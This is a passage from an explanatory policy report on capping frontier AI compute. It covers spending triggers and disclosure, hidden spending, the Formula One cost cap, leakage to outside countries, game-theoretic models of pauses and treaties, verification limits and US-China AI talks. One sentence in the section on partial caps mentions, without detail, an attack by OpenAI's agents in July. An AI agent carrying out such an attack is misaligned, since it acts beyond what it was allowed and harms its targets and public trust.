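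Gan estimates how much this last problem could raise the risk of catastrophe. In his model with a single developer, a regulator fixes the shares of compute before it knows how safety research works. In the worst of the 13 cases he considers, the probability of catastrophe ends up 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator could have achieved with a similar rule. Finding out in advance whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate this excess, but learning only whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. The excess arises because safety work that also advances capability delays development less and takes less away from customers, so an informed regulator would have required more of it. These figures are for the main scenario, in which customers can use all the compute that research no longer needs, and they assume that somebody can classify the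 work perfectly at no cost.

### Company-wide triggers and daily disclosure

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of the problems of measuring individual models by regulating companies instead. Their rules would apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeded a threshold. They compare this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

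Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That same month, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from thinking longer about each question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan believe the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A threshold based on OpenAI's total spending would have covered the company regardless of its models' size.

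Regulating the company also covers risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as theft of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an employee. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so the burden would fall on few companies. They leave open what the rules should require.

A trigger needs much less accuracy than a cap. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. If the trigger were $1 billion, the company would have had to hide about three quarters of this spending to escape it, so a dispute over share awards or internal prices would make no difference. Under a $4 billion cap, the same dispute could decide whether it had broken the law. A $1 billion trigger would have missed MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent far less but were building competitive models. The law would also have to combine the spending of companies under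 common control, or a developer could avoid the trigger by splitting into several companies.

Annual figures may be too infrequent for either purpose. Epoch AI's two sets of figures imply that Z.ai spent about $33 million on research compute in the second half of 2024 and about $183 million in the next six months. A regulator that saw only one total for those twelve months would have missed the fivefold increase.

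One online proposal would have every leading lab publish audited figures for its compute spending about once a day, split into training and inference. Labs would monitor each other's figures and alert others if a competitor's spending suddenly rose. Executives who underreported spending would face severe financial and criminal penalties. The argument for the proposal is that compute spending is easier to define than risk, and that public companies already report their cash flows.

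However, the total might barely change when a developer shifts compute to research. Anthropic signs contracts for much of its capacity well before delivery, and this base of compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic moved half of the chips serving its customers to research overnight, it would report about the same total the next day. An alarm would have to rely on the breakdown by use, which is the hardest part to check, and much of the new research might count as inference. The proposal would work better against a developer that suddenly rented many extra chips.

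Publishing the figures could also encourage developers to take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take greater risks when they know more about each other's progress, but Fudenberg and Koh expect developers to hold back more readily when they can see what rivals are doing. Daily reports to the regulator, with less frequent figures for the public, would still let the regulator detect a breach early and would give rivals less to react to.

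### One hidden budget among three

If an aggregate cap of 150 applies to three equal developers, each may spend 50. Suppose one of them reports 50 but hides 20 percent of its spending. It then spends 62.5, which brings the total to 162.5, or 8.3 percent above the cap. If a hundred developers share the same cap equally, each may spend 1.5. One that hides 20 percent then spends 1.875, which raises the total by 0.25 percent.

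| Developers | Limit for each | True spending of the one that hides 20 percent | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 93.75 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 50 | 62.5 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 15 | 18.75 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 0.25% |

More generally, if one of N developers hides a fraction h of its spending, the excess is

h/((1 − h)N).

The number of developers matters only when a few of them cheat. If all of them hide 20 percent of their spending or compute and report the rest as exactly at the cap, the true total is 25 percent over the cap, whether there are two developers or a hundred. A loophole could easily cause this, since every developer's accountants would find it.

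Hidden spending also affects who wins. In a Tullock contest among three developers, one that hides 20 percent of its spending raises its chance of winning from 33 to 38 percent, and each honest rival's chance falls to 31 percent. A regulator that expected one unidentified cheat could lower the official cap to about 138.5 to bring true spending back to 150. But this would limit the honest developers to about 46 each while the cheat spent almost 58, so they would have good reason to cheat too.

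Having few developers makes inspection easier. An agency with 300 inspectors could place 100 in each of three companies, but only three in each of a hundred. It could also compare the developers' reports with sales records from the few chip makers and cloud companies that supply them. These records are not fully independent, because some suppliers own shares in the developers or compete with them.

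Inspectors would also lose the ability to spot misreporting by comparing similar companies. Tax authorities can compare a company with hundreds of others like it and investigate those that stand out. With only three frontier developers, each using different chips, suppliers and business models, all of them would look unusual, so an unusual figure would be weak evidence of misreporting.

### Formula One's cost cap

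Formula One motor racing may be the closest working example of a cap on a few determined competitors. The FIA, which governs the sport, introduced a cost cap in 2021, when ten teams were competing. The basic limit that year was $145 million per team, excluding pay for drivers and the three highest-paid other employees, marketing costs and several other items.

The exclusions made the cap easier for the teams to accept, but they also let teams outbid each other for the best drivers and senior engineers. The same exemption in frontier AI would let the richest developer pay any amount to hire three top researchers, which might matter more than a few thousand extra chips.

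Several teams buy parts and services from sister companies, and the rules require them to count these purchases at fair value, whatever price the companies agreed. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for in-house chips and for compute from investors. Fair value is easier to judge for a gearbox that several teams could buy than for a data center that only one developer uses.

A second limit covers wind-tunnel tests and airflow simulations. Since 2022, the team that won the previous championship has received 70 percent of a standard allowance, the runner-up 75 percent, and so on up to 115 percent for the tenth-placed team. The last team can do about 64 percent more testing than the first. The FIA updates the order halfway through the year. Unlike an AI developer under rank-based limits, a team can't gain a larger allowance by pretending to be slow without losing race results and prize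 money.

In October 2022 the FIA announced that Red Bull Racing had exceeded its 2021 limit of 118.0 million pounds by 1.86 million, or 1.6 percent. The team had wrongly excluded or adjusted about 5.6 million pounds of costs, including some for catering and employer's social security contributions. If it had treated a tax credit correctly, its overspend would have been 0.37 percent. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith. Red Bull accepted a fine of 7 million dollars, about three times the overspend, and a 10 percent cut in its aerodynamic testing allowance for a year, from 70 to 63 percent of the standard amount.

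Even in a sport with ten teams and a rulebook written for them, mistakes about which spending counts came to almost 5 percent of one team's cap. A frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts would have far more items to dispute. The dispute over a tax credit shows that an honest error can determine how serious a breach looks.

The penalty came about ten months after the end of the season in which Red Bull overspent. By then Red Bull had won the 2022 team championship, and in 2023, with less testing than any rival, it won 21 of the 22 races. Its lead may have had little to do with the overspend, but the penalty didn't remove it. Ten months is longer than the usual gap between the leading American AI developers, so a penalty that slow could come after hidden spending had already decided the AI race. An AI regulator would need to check large purchases and training runs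 before they went ahead, because a later fine or smaller allowance could not undo them.

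## Countries and developers outside the cap

A frontier developer can avoid a cap by training its models in a country that hasn't joined it and selling them everywhere else. Formula One teams don't have this option, because they have to race under the FIA's rules to win the championship. An AI cap therefore has to cover every country where somebody could build frontier systems, or the countries that adopt it need another way to restrain outsiders.

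### Leakage

Leakage is the extra development that a cap causes in places it does not cover. If capped developers cut their spending by 10 billion dollars and outsiders respond by spending 3 billion more, the leakage rate is 30 percent.

Developers can cause leakage by moving their computing abroad. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, they can rent data centers in another jurisdiction to escape checks that depend on chips' location, and Chinese companies already rent a good part of their compute abroad. Leakage can also occur when chips go to buyers outside the cap. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. If its factories sell everything they can produce, any chip that a capped developer does not buy goes to somebody else. Leakage in chips could then approach 100 percent unless governments restricted sales to outsiders or limited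 production.

Outsiders may also change their spending in response to changes in their rivals' spending. Suppose three equal developers compete for the $120 billion prize in the benchmark contest, and one is outside the cap. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Limit on each of the two capped developers | Outsider's spending | Total spending | Outsider's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each spends 26.7) | 26.7 | 80 | 33% |
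| 16.7 | 29.9 | 63.2 | 47% |
| 10.4 | 29.2 | 50 | 58% |
| 5 | 24.6 | 34.6 | 71% |

Limiting each of the three developers to 16.7 would bring total spending down to 50. If one developer is outside the limit, the total is 63.2, mostly because the outsider maintains its original spending, and leakage is only 16 percent. To reach 50 while the outsider remains unlimited, the other two must cut their spending to 10.4 each, and the outsider becomes the favorite. Under a very strict limit, the outsider spends less than it did originally because it has so little competition.

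### Diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from the leader to its followers, for example through published research, departing employees or copied outputs. It partly counteracts the problem of outsiders, because a leader that slows down gives followers less to learn from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower country whose monthly progress is

own research + δ × (gap to the leader),

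where δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and advances by 1 unit a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would need at its initial pace, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 3 units, diffusion supplies only 0.4 a month, and near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research.

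Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project. They imply that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a share nobody has measured directly.

Even so, the follower greatly reduces what the leading country can achieve alone. In Gan's racing model without foreign rivals, the common rule set a research share of 0.06 percent. If the leader kept to that share while a follower raced abroad, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months. The leader needs a share of at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead until it completes the takeoff period.

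| Policy in the leading country | Global catastrophe probability if the first arrival ends the danger | If both countries complete the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Research share of 2.5%, the usual 5% for safety | 57% | 83% |
| Research share of 5%, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
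| Research only with older models | 87% | 97% |

The middle column assumes that the first country to complete the takeoff period can end the danger from the other country, perhaps by defending everyone against that country's systems. This assumption matters more than most of the policies.

The last two policies would lower the risk from the leader's own systems but raise the global risk above that of an unrestrained race. They slow the leader mostly late in the takeoff period, so the follower can catch up when systems are most dangerous.

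### The case against a partial cap

Opponents fear that a cap will slow the developers that obey it and let whoever cares least about the danger take the lead. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while preventing others from enforcing its obligations. The institute expects agreed AI rules to disadvantage the United States disproportionately.

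A lost lead may also be hard to recover. RAND, an American research organization, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that lasts because better systems bring more use, which pays for further improvements. If AI works like this, a country that falls behind during a cap cannot count on catching up afterwards.

Gan's figures partly support the fear. In a full-speed race, the follower's systems account for 13 of the 80 percentage points of risk. When the leader limits its research share to 2.5 percent, they account for 33 of 57, though the total risk is lower. The follower is more dangerous partly because Gan assumes that it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In the version where both countries complete the takeoff period, a 12-month pause by the leader would reduce the risk to 62 percent instead of 94 percent if the follower learned equally fast.

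The objection is therefore strong against a strict cap that lasts for years in only some countries, but weaker against a pause shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. It also assumes that the outsider is the careless one, which officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt after the attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

### Governments are few as well

Even if a cap covers every developer, governments still choose the limits, and only a few of them have frontier developers. Each of these governments wants tight limits abroad and a loose one at home, because its own companies benefit from any additional compute while other countries share the danger.

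The steep-harm example from the choice between caps and taxes shows how large the effect can be. Developers worldwide value the next unit of compute at 12 − Q when they use Q units in total, and that unit does 3Q of harm. Suppose n equal countries share the developers and the harm, and each sets a limit for its own developers. A government counts only one nth of the harm, so it stops when

12 − Q = 3Q/n.

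Total compute is then 12n/(n + 3).

| Governments choosing separately | Total compute |
|---|---|
| 1, or all acting together | 3 |
| 2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 |
| No limits anywhere | 12 |

Two governments achieve most of the reduction without negotiating, because each country suffers half of the harm its own developers cause. A treaty could bring the total down to 3 by limiting each country to 1.5 units. But if one country kept to its 1.5, the other would prefer about 2.8 for its own developers, so both would have reason to cheat or bargain for exceptions.

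Rivalry makes agreement harder. If each government also placed an extra value of 3 on every unit its developers used, because it might bring power over the other country, two governments would choose a total of 6 instead of 4.8. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a more pessimistic model of the United States and China. In that model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does, so both do.

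### Two designs for a global limit

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty for a global compute cap in November 2023. It would ban AI systems, civilian or military, that take more than 10^24 operations to develop. Systems that take between 10^21 and 10^24 operations would remain legal if their developers could show that they followed safety rules. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues focus on how to enforce a limit and mention 10^25 operations as one possible ceiling.

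| | Miotti and Wasil | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who adjusts the limit | A yearly conference in Geneva, later an international agency | An expert panel, guided by tests of what models can do with less compute |
| Information | States report large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate access for independent evaluators | A global registry of chip production and sales, records of who holds each chip, identity checks on cloud customers |
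| Enforcement | Each state enforces the ban at home and reports suspected breaches to the UN Security Council | Fines, lost production licenses, no access to chipmaking tools, chips that stop when their license runs out |
| Shares for each country | The same ceiling for every system, with a promise to work toward sharing benefits | Production quotas for chipmaking countries and purchase quotas for buyers |

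The largest models now use an estimated 10^27 operations, very roughly, and the treaty's ceiling is about a thousandth of that. The ban also covers possessing and using models above the ceiling, so countries that joined today would have to withdraw models that millions of people already rely on. The future agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that developers could build human-level AI safely.

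The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so two countries without frontier developers could bring it into force. A member could leave with six months' notice. Since the United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, reporting either of them to the Council would probably achieve little.

With a ceiling on each system, governments don't have to agree on national shares, but a country with more chips can train more systems of the permitted size. Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit the number of chips, so governments would have to divide them. They propose that chip-producing countries coordinate through an international agreement to assign quotas to their manufacturers. An oversight council, perhaps under the G7, the OECD or the UN, would set limits on how many chips each type of buyer could purchase. They want these limits to reflect safety,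 geopolitics and development needs, but give no formula.

That omission is understandable, because every obvious formula favors somebody. Shares based on past use would favor the United States, and population-based shares would favor India and China. Al Ramiah and colleagues also compare the production quotas to those of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. OPEC's members have often exceeded their quotas, and its purpose is to support prices. A chip cartel with a safety mandate would also make the remaining chips more valuable to the companies that sell them.

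### How long an agreement can last

Gan asks when two countries would voluntarily keep an agreement to pause capability research. Both would continue safety research and pay for inspections. If inspectors discover that one country is secretly advancing, the other can restart its own program. The inspectors have to discover this within the "response window", before the cheater has gained a decisive advantage.

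His example gives each country the following payoffs before the cost of monitoring. The units are arbitrary.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A secret advance that the rival does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Suppose inspectors find a secret program at a rate of m per month and the response window lasts w months. The program then escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). Cheating earns 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the rival answers by racing, so it does not pay when

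2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

Each country loses 27m to monitoring. Neither will agree to lose more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. More generally, cooperation is possible when each country gains at least as much from the agreement as it loses to the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

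The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The follower stays just as far behind in capability, but a secret program that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. A program that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 if it starts two years later. The catch-up time falls below the 6.9-month limit at month 18.9, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains.

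This date is an illustration and not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence about what governments value. He also assumed that compute doubles every six months, that the planned pause lasts 36 months, and that a country can restart immediately. The leader's own secret program always needs 12 months to become decisive. Changing these assumptions moves the date considerably:

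| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's window also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
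| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still completes the takeoff period before the follower. If finishing first were all that mattered, the follower could not gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

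The catastrophe risks behind the payoffs are milder than those in Gan's racing scenario. Under the racing scenario's risks, an immediate race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. In the milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation fails almost immediately.

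In this model, closely matched rivals find it harder to cooperate. An equal cap suits equal developers, but when two countries are level, either can take the lead immediately by cheating. A country that is already ahead has time to respond while its rival catches up.

In Gan's model, the window shrinks because chips accumulate, so an agreement that also capped compute by freezing each country's stock of chips would keep it from shrinking. In reality, better algorithms would still shorten the window, though more slowly. The countries would also give up the growing compute that lets safety research expand during the pause.

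### What inspectors can check across borders

In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovery within 12 months is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, because the cheater has a lot to lose. But if someone tried a secret program anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance of discovery would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

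The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it is, or will soon be, possible to verify how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference. Inspectors could also check the origin of training data and whether a developer followed agreed safety tests. They can't reliably check a model's inner workings, since even its developers don't understand them well enough. As with domestic inspections, inspectors can't tell which computations are research from the division between training and inference.

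Inspections between rivals are also difficult because neither trusts the other's equipment. Inspectors could attach tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing chips, but these would show only how hard the chips were working and how much they communicated. Special chips could prove more, but experts disagree about whether they are feasible. Their views range from two years and tens of millions of dollars of work to impossible. The board also suggests neutral data centers that rival countries would build and guard together.

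Al Ramiah and colleagues cite estimates that a software update could add a licensing system to existing chips within a year. Each chip would stop after a fixed number of operations unless an authority renewed its license. A well-funded government could probably defeat the software version, and tamper-proof hardware would take several years to develop. Limits on how many chips can work together are becoming less useful, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across distant groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual communication.

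Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that AI differs fundamentally from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses because compliance is harder to verify. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of undeclared material in dust samples, but a secret training run leaves no comparable residue. A large data center is hard to hide, but its operator can easily conceal what it is used for. Inspections detailed enough to reassure a rival may also show it where to attack or what to steal. Gan's monitoring cost does not include this danger.

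### More outsiders as costs fall

An agreement between two countries becomes less useful as more actors learn to build dangerous systems. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, August 2026) models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, the cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth having, and the authorities have more of them to watch.

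This could happen fast, because at the rates given earlier for better algorithms and cheaper chips, the cost of a given capability falls almost fourfold each year. A capability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $256 million after one year, $66 million after two and $17 million after three. An export control that doubled the cost for outsiders would delay them by about six months, and one that raised it tenfold would delay them by about 20 months.

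Sytsma likewise concludes that export controls and cloud access rules work for only a limited time. Authorities can extend that time with enforcement methods that need few extra resources as the number of actors rises. In the long run, he favors controlling the other things needed to turn an AI capability into harm, such as laboratory materials for a biological weapon, since these may stay scarce after the models become common.

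Other developers already take little time to catch up with the leaders. By the estimates given earlier, free models follow the leaders by about six months, and Chinese models rarely by more than a year. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's range for a foreign follower, which is four to eight months. Once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone with enough chips can run it, and a later cap would not remove the copies already made. So a cap on today's few frontier developers could start with the advantages of a small group and still face dozens of capable outsiders within a few years.

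### Talks between the United States and China

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). At a second summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

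The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. New American export controls on chips overshadowed the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the summit includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

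The United States and China are not close to negotiating a cap. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports, citing Chinese state media, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but that is far from an offer to limit compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

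Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept a cap that would keep it behind, and the leader is unlikely to want one that would let its rival catch up.

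The incident channel could still produce some of what a cap would need. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably assign technical staff to handle the reports.
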